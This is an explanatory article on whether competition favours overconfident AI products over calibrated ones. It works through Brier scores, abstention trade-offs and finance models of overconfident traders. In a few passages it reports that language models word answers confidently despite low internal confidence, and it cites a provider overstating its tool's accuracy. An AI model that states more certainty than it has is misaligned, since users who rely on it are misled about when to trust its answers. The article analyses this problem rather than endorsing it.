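# Can competitive markets select for overconfident AI products over calibrated ones?

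## Calibration, overconfidence and selection by markets

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated AI product gives answers at 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. A product is overconfident when the certainty it states or implies exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when that certainty falls short. This gap matters most to buyers who cannot check an answer on the spot, because they have to judge it mostly by how certain the product seems.

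Economists have argued for decades about whether competition ruins overconfident traders, who overrate the precision of their private information about an asset's value. The older view is that it does, but in some later models these traders outlast rational ones under certain conditions. Applying either result to firms that sell AI answers takes some care, because selling an answer differs from betting on one.

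### Two products with the same accuracy

Suppose two products answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. The first reports 90% confidence in every answer, and the second reports 70%. The first overstates its accuracy by 20 percentage points, but a buyer who only counts correct answers cannot distinguish it from the second, whose confidence matches its accuracy.

The usual way to grade stated probabilities is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) proposed for weather forecasting in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

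- Stating 90%: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25
- Stating 70%: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Almost all of the first product's penalty comes from the 30 wrong answers. More generally, if a share *q* of the answers is right and the product attaches the same probability *p* to each, the score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Changing the stated confidence affects only the second term, the squared gap, which here is 0.2² = 0.04. It vanishes when *p* equals *q*, so exaggeration can only hurt. So can modesty: a product that attached 50% to everything would also score 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and would give 0.50 and 0.42.)

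Real models can perform equally well on the same tasks but differ in how confident they are. In *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), AI models forecast their own success on 93 programming tasks before attempting them. Three of the models each solved 80.6% of the tasks, but their average forecasts were 92.9%, 76.5% and 63.2%.

The harm to a buyer from the 20-point overstatement depends on the stakes. Suppose acting on a right answer earns the buyer $10 and acting on a wrong one costs $40. Acting is then worthwhile only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. A buyer who believes the stated 90% acts on all 100 answers, gains $700 and loses $1,200, for a net loss of $500. A buyer who sees the true figure of 70% doesn't act and loses nothing. If a wrong answer cost only $10, the threshold would fall to 50%, both buyers would act on every answer, and the false 90% would do no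 harm. Calibration is therefore valuable because it lets buyers know when not to rely on the product. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) defines its value in the same way, as the loss a user expects from being unable to screen out tasks where relying on the AI does damage. In that model, the value shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable.

Psychologists use "overconfidence" more loosely. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) identifies three meanings in the research literature: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. These don't always occur together. On hard tasks, for example, people tend to overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others. The first and third meanings are equivalent when someone assigns a probability to a single answer,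 which is the case that matters for AI answers. The finance models mostly concern traders who are too certain that their private signals are accurate.

### Where the overconfidence sits

An AI product has at least three places where confidence and accuracy can part company, and a buyer sees only two of them.

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, so it has a form of internal confidence before it puts anything into words. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, tie this confidence to consistency. A model is internally uncertain to the extent that it would give conflicting answers if asked the same question again. It is internally overconfident when it keeps giving the same false answer. Yona and colleagues class these cases as honest mistakes,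 which only more knowledge can correct.

Even when an answer includes no number, its wording conveys a level of certainty, which is lower for "I might be mistaken" than for a flat statement. According to Yona and colleagues, current models typically word their answers confidently even when their internal confidence is low. In a February 2026 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, the mathematician Terence Tao similarly complained that AI tools are less useful because they usually give no good indication of how sure they are, or else always claim complete certainty. People also generally overestimate the accuracy of language-model answers, according to UC Irvine (2025), the lead researcher's university. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the "calibration gap" in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

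Wording also affects what counts as a hallucination, which is a plausible falsehood that an AI system states as fact. The same falsehood offered as a guess is still an error, but the reader has been warned.

Finally, the firm that sells the product (the provider) makes its own claims in advertisements and sales material. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Workado, which had advertised a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC said independent testing on general-purpose content found 53% accuracy, when guessing at random between the two possible answers would give about 50%. It alleged that Workado's model had been trained only for academic text. This kind of overconfidence can arise without anything unusual in the model, because a provider can measure accuracy honestly on one kind of material and then sell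 the product for another.

The three can vary independently. A model with well-calibrated internal probabilities may give answers that express no doubt, and a company may advertise a carefully hedged product recklessly. Buyers can respond to wording, claims and results, but not to internal probabilities, which they never see.

### Failing by caution

Yona and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A product that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

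Brier saw the same problem in rain forecasts. He wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies did not show that forecasts were useful, and that the most useful ones were generally close to 0% or 100%. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the original scale (lower is better), the best possible score for a constant forecast. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather situation, scored 0.19.

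Abstention, meaning declining to answer or saying "I don't know", also has a drawback, because the model withholds some correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct ones. Out of 100 questions, that is 39 of the 75 it would have got right. The size of the loss depends on discrimination, which they measure as the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). The simulated model scored 0.71, and published results on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would discard about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

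A cautious product may withhold too much, so a buyer who drops it for a blunter one is not necessarily making a mistake, and a provider whose product seldom abstains is not necessarily cheating anyone. To show that a market favours overconfidence, one would have to show that expressing certainty increases sales beyond what accuracy and completeness can explain. Yona and colleagues prefer that a model answer and express doubt that matches its internal confidence, rather than answer flatly or stay silent. This keeps the information, but the buyer must still decide what to do with an answer given with 60% confidence.

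### How a market selects

Market selection is the growth of some types of trader, firm or product at the expense of others because they earn or sell more. The classic statement is by the economist Armen Alchian. His *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) set out to explain why firms might behave sensibly even if nobody in them can calculate the best course of action. He argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only people still driving are on that road, and an observer might think they had planned well.

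Milton Friedman applied similar logic to speculation. He wrote that arguing that speculators generally destabilise prices is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money" (quoted in Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets*, 2010). To push prices away from their proper level, a speculator must on average buy when the price is high and sell when it is low, and anyone who does that for long runs out of money. The same argument applies to overconfident traders, who keep paying too much for the assets they favour because they trust their own estimates too much.

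Selection needs variation, a measure of success, and a process by which the successful grow. In Alchian's account of markets, innovation takes the place of mutation, positive profits take the place of natural selection, and imitation takes the place of heredity, as firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others. Accuracy is not one of these requirements, so a market rewards it only to the extent that profit tracks it. Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed, but profit is not designed for that purpose.

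Alchian's claim was also weaker than the slogan "survival of the fittest" suggests. He noted that success depends on beating actual competitors, so somebody wins a race even if every runner loafs. Likewise, if every AI product on sale is overconfident, the market can only select among overconfident products. Greater uncertainty also makes profits more likely to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long run of success in a large field is therefore weak evidence of skill.

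John Maynard Keynes had earlier argued that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 in three months, a point the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research sets against Friedman's view. A trader who has to sell soon profits by predicting other people's opinions. He may be right about the asset but run out of money before that helps him, which may not be until much later.

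### Who pays when the answer is wrong

A trader who acts on a bad estimate loses his own money. If a contract pays $1 when some event happens, and the true chance is 70%, a trader who believes the chance is 90% will pay 80 cents for it, expecting to make 10 cents. On average he loses 10 cents, and each loss leaves him with less money to bet on his next estimate.

Trading records roughly fit this picture. Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016), in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, review a study of 78,000 clients of a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. Frequent and infrequent traders earned similar returns before costs, but frequent traders did much worse after costs, and every group except the least active fifth earned less than an S&P 500 index fund. Few studies measure overconfidence directly, so the link from heavy trading to overconfidence is partly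 an inference. Daniel and Hirshleifer also explain that losses may not make investors less overconfident, because investors credit gains to their own skill and blame losses on bad luck. Markets can still select against investors who don't learn, because their accounts shrink whatever they believe, but only if they don't keep topping up those accounts from their salaries.

Overconfidence loses the trader money, but it can bring a provider revenue, at least at first. Suppose the buyer who gains $10 from a right answer and loses $40 by acting on a wrong one also pays a fee of $1 per answer. If the product states 90%, the buyer takes all 100 answers and ends up $600 down, while the provider collects $100. If the product states its true accuracy of 70%, the buyer stays away and the provider collects nothing. Whether overconfidence continues to bring in revenue depends on what the buyer later finds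 out, how soon, and whether the buyer can then leave, warn others, demand a refund or sue. The time between the answer and the discovery, the feedback delay, has no close counterpart in the 80-cent bet, where the trader pays for his error at settlement whether or not he ever understands it.

The two cases do not correspond neatly to finance and AI. An investment fund manager bets largely with clients' money and collects fees even in bad years, so he is closer to the provider than to the trader. A contract can also put a provider in the trader's position. Fradkin and Krishnan model a buyer who pays an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, only if the task succeeds, while the agent's side bears the running costs. If an attempt costs 70 cents and succeeds 70% of the time, the break-even price is $1 per success. A provider who believes the success rate is 90% will offer to do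 the work for 78 cents, win more business and lose about 16 cents per attempt. In the trial system that Fradkin and Krishnan built, however, the operator who assigned the tasks paid the running costs directly, so much of the expense of a failed attempt fell on the operator's side.

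## Finance models in which overconfident traders outlast rational ones

A trader who overpays loses money on average, and no finance model contradicts this. But since the 1990s, economists have described markets in which overconfidence also earns money, sometimes more than it costs. In some of these models, the overconfident trader gains because rivals know he will trade a lot and so trade less themselves. In others, traders don't react to one another, and the overconfident trader earns more because he takes risks that a rational trader, who correctly judges how precise his information is, would turn down.

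### Making a rival hold back

Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, modelled two informed traders who are both large enough to move the price. When either buys, the asset becomes more expensive for both. This structure resembles a Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their joint output rises. A firm that can commit in advance to a large output does well there because its rival's best response is to produce less. Kyle and Wang showed that overconfidence can serve as this kind of commitment. The commitment effect is the gain from being known to act aggressively, which leads rivals to hold back.

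A simplified version is enough to see it. In models of this family a dealer usually sets the price after seeing the total of all orders, and how strongly the price responds depends on how everyone trades. The simplification is to hold that response fixed. Suppose both traders see the same signal, which means that the asset is worth 1 more than its current price, and suppose each unit that either of them buys raises the price by 1. If they buy *x*₁ and *x*₂, every unit earns 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂, and trader 1 makes

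*x*₁(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂).

A trader who overrates the signal's precision values the signal at more than its true worth. Suppose trader 1 values it at *k*₁ times its true worth and trader 2 at *k*₂ times. Trader 1 maximises *x*₁(*k*₁ − *x*₁ − *x*₂) by choosing *x*₁ = (*k*₁ − *x*₂)/2. Trader 2 reasons the same way, and solving the two equations together gives *x*₁ = (2*k*₁ − *k*₂)/3 and *x*₂ = (2*k*₂ − *k*₁)/3. Each trader buys according to his own belief, but the profits depend on what the signal is really worth. In each cell below, trader 1's profit comes first.

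| | Trader 2 has *k* = 1 | Trader 2 has *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 has *k* = 1 | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.071, 0.124 |
| Trader 1 has *k* = 1.2 | 0.124, 0.071 | 0.080, 0.080 |

When both traders are rational, each buys 0.333 units. If trader 1 becomes overconfident, he buys 0.467, and trader 2, expecting the price to rise further, cuts back to 0.267. The margin on each unit shrinks from 0.333 to 0.267, but trader 1 holds enough extra units that his profit rises.

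This is a prisoner's dilemma. A trader earns more by being overconfident (*k* = 1.2) than by being rational, whether the rival is rational (0.124 instead of 0.111) or overconfident (0.080 instead of 0.071). Yet when both are overconfident, each earns 0.080, less than the 0.111 each would earn if both were rational. Kyle and Wang get the same outcome, for some parameter values, in a game between two investment funds. Both funds hire overconfident managers, and either fund would earn less if it alone switched to rational ones.

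Exaggeration raises profit only up to a point. Against a rational rival, profit peaks at 0.125 when *k* is 1.25, and by 1.5 it has fallen back to 0.111, the same as with no exaggeration. The value 1.2 in the table comes from *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* (Heifetz and Spiegel, 2001), which applies the same algebra to a large population whose members meet in random pairs and whose more successful types spread. When one player's action hurts the other as much as it does here, realists and extreme optimists die out, and the whole population ends up exaggerating by 20%.

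Overconfident traders can also beat rational ones in the richer model of *Irrational Market Makers* (Germain, Rousseau and Vanhems, 2013), where many informed traders each have their own signal and a dealer sets the price. How far a trader can overrate his signal and still beat the rational traders depends on how noisy the signals are. If the variance of the signal's error equals the variance of the asset's value, the paper's formula gives a limit of four times the signal's true precision. If the error variance is twice as large, the limit drops to about 1.7 times. Underconfident traders always do worse than rational ones if the dealer is rational, but they can do better when the dealer and the traders misjudge the asset's average value in opposite directions. Whether overconfidence or underconfidence is advantageous therefore depends on who else is in the market and what mistakes they make.

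### What the commitment effect needs

In the simplified game, suppose trader 2 doesn't know that trader 1 is overconfident and buys the usual 0.333. Trader 1 buys 0.433, the price climbs, and he earns 0.101, which is less than he would have made by judging the signal correctly. Now suppose instead that trader 1 is rational but trader 2 believes he has *k* = 1.2. Trader 2 buys only 0.267, so trader 1 buys 0.367 and earns 0.134, more than any figure in the table. Trader 1 therefore profits from being thought overconfident, while actually being overconfident reduces his profit. *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market* (Hirshleifer and Luo, 2000) notes that in the commitment models generally, trading more aggressively lowers expected profit if other traders' behaviour stays the same. It quotes Benos, who extended the idea to traders whose signals only partly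 agree and wrote that his result came "from a first mover advantage, not from excessive risk-taking".

In Heifetz and Spiegel's model, the 20% exaggeration falls to about 10.5% if players recognise each other's type only half the time, and selection favours realism if they never do. The exaggeration also shrinks when players spend part of their time on problems with no opponent, because a reputation for boldness can't deter anyone there.

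The manager's pay contract can also remove the advantage of overconfidence. Kyle and Wang concluded that a fund facing a major rival should sometimes hire an overconfident manager, and Wang (2001) found that funds with such managers grow faster. Palomino and Sadrieh (2003), in *Overconfidence and Delegated Portfolio Management*, object that both results assume the manager's interests already match the fund's. In their model, the fund designs the manager's pay. He gets a flat sum if the portfolio fails to beat the safe asset, and an amount that rises with the return if it does. Under that contract, rational and overconfident managers both take the largest position the fund allows, in whichever direction their signal points. They therefore earn the same returns, and overconfidence has no effect on the price. The result requires that the fund knows which type it is hiring, that research is not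 too expensive, and that the manager's alternatives are not too attractive.

Even then the fund may select for overconfidence, because an overconfident applicant can be cheaper to hire. He overestimates how often he will earn the bonus, so he accepts worse terms. If he also overestimates his prospects elsewhere, he holds out for better terms, and the fund may prefer the rational applicant. Palomino and Sadrieh find that, under some conditions, a fund that cannot tell the two types apart offers a choice of contracts, and the overconfident managers pick the one that makes them research harder. These managers then earn higher returns with less risk than the rational managers.

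A provider is to its AI model roughly what the fund is to its manager. The provider can make the model abstain when its confidence is below some level, or rescale its probabilities before a customer sees them. So a market could favour a model that is internally overconfident, perhaps because it is cheaper to build, even if the product on sale is not overconfident.

### Would an AI provider back off?

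Visibility is probably the easiest condition for AI firms to meet. A provider can buy access to a rival's product, ask it questions with known answers and measure how far its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

AI providers are much less likely than traders to yield to a bold rival. A rational trader retreats because his rival's purchases make each further unit less profitable to him. A provider has no obvious reason to word its answers more cautiously when a competitor starts claiming 90%, and if customers compare the claims, the natural reply is to claim more. Heifetz and Spiegel's general result covers this case. The outcome depends on whether a bold action hurts the rival and whether the rival responds with less of the same or more. Bold actions hurt the rival in both the trading game and an arms race. Traders respond by doing less, so overconfidence spreads. In an arms race rivals respond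 by doing more, and the population drifts towards moderate pessimism because a player known for restraint provokes less. If exaggerated claims about AI work like an arms race, the commitment effect favours providers who underrate what a bold claim will bring in. Exaggeration might still win customers directly, but that would be a different mechanism from Kyle and Wang's.

A commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Heifetz and Spiegel's optimists stay optimistic because they dismiss a constant share of their bad results as flukes. This helps them because a rival who expected them to become realistic would not back off. An AI provider can change how its product words its answers in the next release, so a competitor has little reason to back off in response to wording that may be gone in a month.

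Decisions about capacity are closer to the trading game. A firm might stay out of a line of business, or build fewer data centres, because an optimistic rival is already spending heavily. This commitment effect is plausible, but it depends on overconfident executives who misjudge demand, and their product could still be perfectly calibrated.

If providers compete on price, the outcome depends on what they are overconfident about. Heifetz and Spiegel mention sellers of similar but not identical products. In an example worked from their algebra, each provider's sales equal 1, minus its own markup over cost, plus half its rival's markup. If both judge the market correctly, each charges a markup of 0.667 and earns 0.444. If one overrates demand for its product by 0.1, it charges more, and its rival raises its price too. The overconfident provider then earns 0.446 and the rational one 0.462, so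 both gain at their customers' expense, but the rational one gains more.

Overconfidence about the product's success rate has the opposite effect. Like the provider in the earlier example who was paid only for successes, a firm that overestimates its success rate underestimates the cost of each success and charges too little. Suppose one provider here underestimates its cost by 0.1. It cuts its price, and its rival has to cut too. The overconfident provider now earns 0.438, down from 0.444, so an owner who wants to maximize profit would not choose this bias as a strategy. But the rival earns only 0.427, and the overconfident provider makes 52% of the sales. Whether the market has selected for overconfidence here depends on whether a provider grows by earning more than it did before or by outselling its rival.

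### When no trader can move the price

Most traders are price-takers: they are too small to move the price, so they treat it as given. A reputation for boldness is useless to them. Heifetz and Spiegel say this is why other models, in which wealth moves to accurate traders, reach the opposite conclusion from theirs. But Hirshleifer and Luo's traders are also price-takers, and the overconfident ones survive.

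Their market lasts one period and contains a safe asset, which always pays 1, and a risky asset. Rational and overconfident traders all see the same signal about the risky asset, which equals its true payoff plus a random error. Noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, push the price around. The symbols are:

- *a*: how strongly the rational and overconfident traders dislike risk
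- σθ²: the variance of the risky asset's payoff
- σε²: the true variance of the error in the signal
- σc²: the variance that overconfident traders believe the error has, which is positive but smaller than σε²
- σx²: the variance of the noise traders' total demand

Write *s* for the signal, *p* for the price and *m* for the asset's average payoff. Hirshleifer and Luo's demand function, slightly rearranged, says that a trader buys

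(1/*a*) × [(*m* − *p*)/σθ² + (*s* − *p*)/σ²],

where the last σ² is σε² for a rational trader and σc² for an overconfident one. The first term is a bet that the price is out of line with the asset's average payoff, and everybody makes it equally. The second is a bet on the signal. Because σc² is smaller than σε², the overconfident trader makes this bet larger. He holds what a rational trader holds, plus an additional position proportional to *s* − *p*.

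He therefore out-earns the rational trader whenever that additional position makes money on average, which means whenever the gap between signal and price predicts where the payoff will land. Noise trading helps him. When noise traders dump the asset, the price falls below the signal for no good reason, and buying is profitable. Other overconfident traders hurt him, because they have already pushed the price too far towards the signal, error included. Working out the price at which supply meets demand, and averaging over all possible signals and noise, shows that the additional position is profitable as long as

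*share* × (σε² − σc²)/σc² < *a*²σx²σθ²,

where *share* is the overconfident fraction of the informed traders. The fraction on the left is the proportion by which an overconfident trader overrates the signal's precision (precision is 1 divided by variance), so the whole left side is the average overrating among informed traders. The right side measures the opportunity that noise traders create and that rational traders are too cautious to use up.

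Hirshleifer and Luo then assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common. If the overconfident are ahead, their share grows, the left side rises, and the process continues until the two sides are equal or no rational traders remain. The surviving overconfident share is therefore

*a*²σx²σc²σθ² / (σε² − σc²), capped at 1.

Take *a* = σθ² = σε² = 1 and σx² = 0.5, so that the right side of the inequality is 0.5.

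| σc² | Each overconfident trader overrates precision by | Surviving overconfident share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 400% | 12.5% |

In the last two rows, the average overrating across the market is exactly 50%, which is the most that the noise traders can sustain. Mildly overconfident traders stay below that limit even when they make up the whole market, so rational traders disappear. If the overconfident traders are extreme, the market reaches the limit when they are only an eighth of the population.

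Mildly overconfident traders do best in the table only in the sense that they can become common without making the trade unprofitable for each other. The formula compares one overconfident type at a time with rational traders, and extremely overconfident traders each earn more while they are rare. In a market that is otherwise entirely rational, a single extreme trader with σc² = 0.2 earns 0.75, a single milder one with σc² = 0.5 earns 0.375, and everyone else earns 0.25.

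The profits for σc² = 0.5 show the crowding:

| Overconfident share | Rational trader's profit | Overconfident trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 100% (close to it for the rational figure) | 0.222 | 0.167 |

Selection moves the market to the middle row, where both types earn less than rational traders earned at the start. The informed traders as a group have again competed away some of their profit, without any trader outwitting another, and the noise traders lose less. Hirshleifer and Luo illustrate the effect of crowding on prices with TheGlobe.com, an internet company whose shares went on sale at $9 on 13 November 1998. Enthusiastic individual investors pushed the price to $97 within hours, and it fell by about a third by the end of the day.

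Without noise trading (σx² = 0), the formula gives a share of zero. Only the overconfident traders' own overreaction then moves the price away from a sensible value, and rational traders profit by betting against it. Hirshleifer and Luo keep the amount of noise trading constant and don't let selection act on the noise traders, reasoning that people will always need to sell for cash now and then. The overconfident traders' survival depends on this assumption, because they would lose their source of profit if losses gradually drove the noise traders out.

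A more volatile asset also raises the share of overconfident traders. Rational traders make money by selling when the price looks high and buying when it looks low. Volatility makes this riskier, because a high price might well reflect a high payoff. Overconfident traders are less deterred by that risk because they trust the signal more than rational traders do.

In this model, the market moves to the same share from any initial mix. By contrast, Palomino and Sadrieh report that in Wang's 2001 paper, moderately overconfident traders come to dominate a large population only if their initial share exceeds some threshold. A few of them entering a rational market might therefore fail to become dominant.

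### Profit without the risk

The result also depends on whether a type spreads through higher profits or higher expected utility. Hirshleifer and Luo's overconfident traders earn higher profits but have lower expected utility, meaning they are worse off once their risk is taken into account. At any given price, the rational trader takes the best position for someone with his dislike of risk, and the overconfident trader departs from it.

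The difference can be large. In the earlier example, the single overconfident trader with σc² = 0.5 earns 0.375 against the rational traders' 0.25. The model adjusts for risk by subtracting half of *a* times the variance of the trader's wealth. Using the true variance, this leaves an average of 0.125 for a rational trader and about −0.03 for the overconfident one, who would have been better off not trading. If types spread according to their utility, overconfidence would disappear from this market whatever the other parameters were.

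Hirshleifer and Luo defend their choice on the grounds that one meeting is enough to learn how much another trader made, but the risk he took is harder to judge from a single result. In the process they describe, traders meet at random and sometimes copy whoever made more. This seems realistic, and it extends to buyers of AI products who compare the number of tasks completed and don't see how much damage the failures might have done.

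Other parts of the model fit AI firms less well. Price-taking traders profit from a mispriced asset, and a firm that sells answers has no such asset to buy, though an AI agent that trades or bids for its owner might. A provider that sells millions of separate answers can also expect good and bad results to average out, so it has little reason to turn down a profitable risk. The surviving overconfident share depends on the square of risk aversion, *a*. Cutting *a* from 1 to 0.1 in the example with σc² = 0.5 reduces that share from 50% to 0.5%, because rational traders who hardly mind risk already exploit nearly all the mispricing. The argument would apply better to a risk that doesn't average out, such as a lawsuit large enough to bankrupt the company. The traders also overreact to a valid signal, whereas a provider whose product hallucinates relies on false information.

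### Reward for bearing risk

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) presents an older model, in which some traders misjudge how much returns vary. Hirshleifer and Luo explain that traders who underestimate the risk hold more of the risky asset, and risky assets pay more on average because most people want compensation for holding them. If shares return 7% a year on average and a safe deposit returns 2%, an investor with everything in shares averages 7% and one with 60% in shares averages 5%. The bolder investor earns more on average without needing a signal or noise-driven bargains. De Long and colleagues found that traders who underestimate risk eventually hold a large share of total wealth with a probability close to one, even though they take excessive risk and spend more.

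In De Long and colleagues' model, overconfident traders have no effect on prices. A group that came to own most of the market would almost certainly affect them, and models that let prices respond to such traders often find that wealth moves to accurate traders. To show that their result didn't depend on a reward for holding risky assets, Hirshleifer and Luo set the total supply of the risky asset to zero, so that for every trader who owns some, another owes some, and simply holding more earns nothing on average. They add that their overconfident traders would still do well if they exaggerated only what the signal implies and judged the risk correctly. De Long and colleagues' result, by contrast, requires traders to underestimate risk.

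In a later model, from *On the survival of earnings fixated traders in an informational environment* (Luo, 2018), underestimating risk does not help traders. The model keeps the competitive market, the signal that arrives before trading and the rule that more profitable types spread. Its biased traders fixate on a company's earnings, which leads them to underestimate both the risk of its shares and their average payoff. They earn less than rational traders and eventually disappear. Noise traders create bargains in this market too, but traders who undervalue the asset are less able to take advantage of them. These traders are not overconfident in the sense of overrating a signal, so the result does not contradict Hirshleifer and Luo's formula. It does contradict the common explanation of that formula, that people who underestimate risk are better at exploiting other people's mistakes. To help,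 underestimating risk has to be combined with an error that leads to profitable trades.

Overconfident traders seem to last in at least one real market. Oberlechner and Osler (2012), in *Survival of Overconfidence in Currency Markets*, found that currency dealers underestimate uncertainty and overestimate their own professional success, and that dealers with long experience are neither more nor less overconfident than their junior colleagues. If trading losses drove out overconfident dealers, the experienced ones should be less overconfident. But dealers usually trade with their bank's money, and the bank decides whether they stay. Overconfident dealers may survive because overconfidence makes money in this market, or only because the bank's limits on their positions keep it from losing much money.

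## Finance models in which wealth moves to accurate traders

In Hirshleifer and Luo's model, overconfident traders spread because people copy whoever earned more. In another family of models, traders don't copy each other. Each trader bets with the money his earlier bets have left him, so his influence on the market depends on his wealth. These models mostly support Friedman's view that inaccurate traders eventually lose out, but the result depends on several assumptions and can take a long time to appear.

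### Two bettors and a pool

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey of this research, starts from a market that works like a betting pool. Each trader divides his stake between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the probability he gives each. This is the best policy for someone with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of his wealth equally.

Suppose two bettors with $100 each bet on a type of event that happens 70% of the time. The accurate bettor believes the chance is 70%, so he puts $70 on yes and $30 on no. The overconfident bettor believes it is 90%, so he puts $90 on yes and $10 on no. Whoever bet on the correct outcome shares the $200 in proportion to their stakes on it. If the event happens, the overconfident bettor has $112.50 and the accurate one has $87.50. If it doesn't, the overconfident bettor has $50 and the accurate one has $150.

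The ratio of the overconfident bettor's wealth to the accurate one's is therefore multiplied by 9/7 after a yes and by 1/3 after a no. After ten events, seven of which happen, it stands at (9/7)⁷ × (1/3)³ = 0.215, whatever the order, and the overconfident bettor has about $35 of the $200. In general, if the true frequency is *q* and a bettor believes *p*, the logarithm of his wealth relative to an accurate bettor's falls on average by

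*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

per bet. This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler distance, between the truth and the belief. For a belief of 90% it is 0.154, so the wealth ratio halves about every 4.5 bets.

| Belief, when the truth is 70% | Average log loss per bet | Bets for relative wealth to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.082 | 8.4 |
| 60% | 0.022 | 32 |
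| 72% | 0.001 | about 700 |
| 80% | 0.028 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.154 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 0.778 | 0.9 |

The Brier score penalises forecasts of 50% and 90% equally here, but the 90% bettor loses money to the pool almost twice as fast as the 50% bettor. So if AI products had to bet like this, overconfidence would lose them more money than an equal amount of underconfidence.

The price of a yes contract in the pool is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 80 cents and drifts towards 70 as wealth moves between bettors. Blume and Easley show that the bettors' shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities would if she treated each bettor's belief as a competing hypothesis.

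In the long run, the market price can't be more accurate than the most accurate trader, and it can be less accurate than it was at the start. Suppose the only two bettors have equal wealth and believe the probability is 62% and 80%. The price begins at 71 cents, very close to the true probability. But 62% is closer to the truth in relative entropy, so that bettor eventually ends up with the money and the price settles at 62 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when a market selects the most accurate trader, it loses the accuracy it gained from opposite biases cancelling out.

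### Counting outcomes instead of years

A bettor who believes the probability is 72% takes about 700 bets, on average, to lose half of his wealth relative to the accurate bettor. After 700 bets, he still has slightly more than a one in four chance of being ahead. For small errors, the number of bets needed is proportional to the inverse square of the error, so a bettor who exaggerates half as much takes about four times as many bets to fall equally far behind.

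The formula doesn't include time, so how long 700 bets take depends on how often events settle. They take about two years if one event settles each day, and about 175 years if one settles each quarter. Money bet on an event doesn't change hands until the event settles, so this kind of selection can't go faster than outcomes become known, however much the traders trade in the meantime.

### Higher average wealth, lower typical wealth

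The overconfident traders in the previous section often earned more on average, which seems to contradict the result from the betting pool. Part of the explanation is that average wealth and typical wealth can move in opposite directions.

Suppose the two bettors now bet at even money against a bookmaker, so that neither affects the odds. The overconfident bettor's wealth grows by 32% a bet on average, against 16% for the accurate one, but the higher average comes from a few extraordinary winning streaks. Over a long run in which 70% of the events happen, the overconfident bettor's wealth shrinks by about 7% a bet, while the accurate bettor's grows by nearly 9%.

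De Long and colleagues argued that a group of overconfident traders could thrive even though each member's share of wealth would probably shrink. Blume and Easley reply that this argument takes two limits in the wrong order, by letting the number of traders go to infinity before time does. Somebody is always on a winning streak if there are infinitely many traders, but with any fixed number the streaks all end eventually and the group's share of wealth goes to zero. Their objection seems right for a fixed population, and the number of AI providers is small, but it doesn't address a market in which new overconfident firms keep replacing those that fail.

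### Why saving matters

Proportional betting is a special case. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) starts from a 1992 result by Blume and Easley. If all traders save by the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth, but if nobody does this, the winners need not be the most accurate traders.

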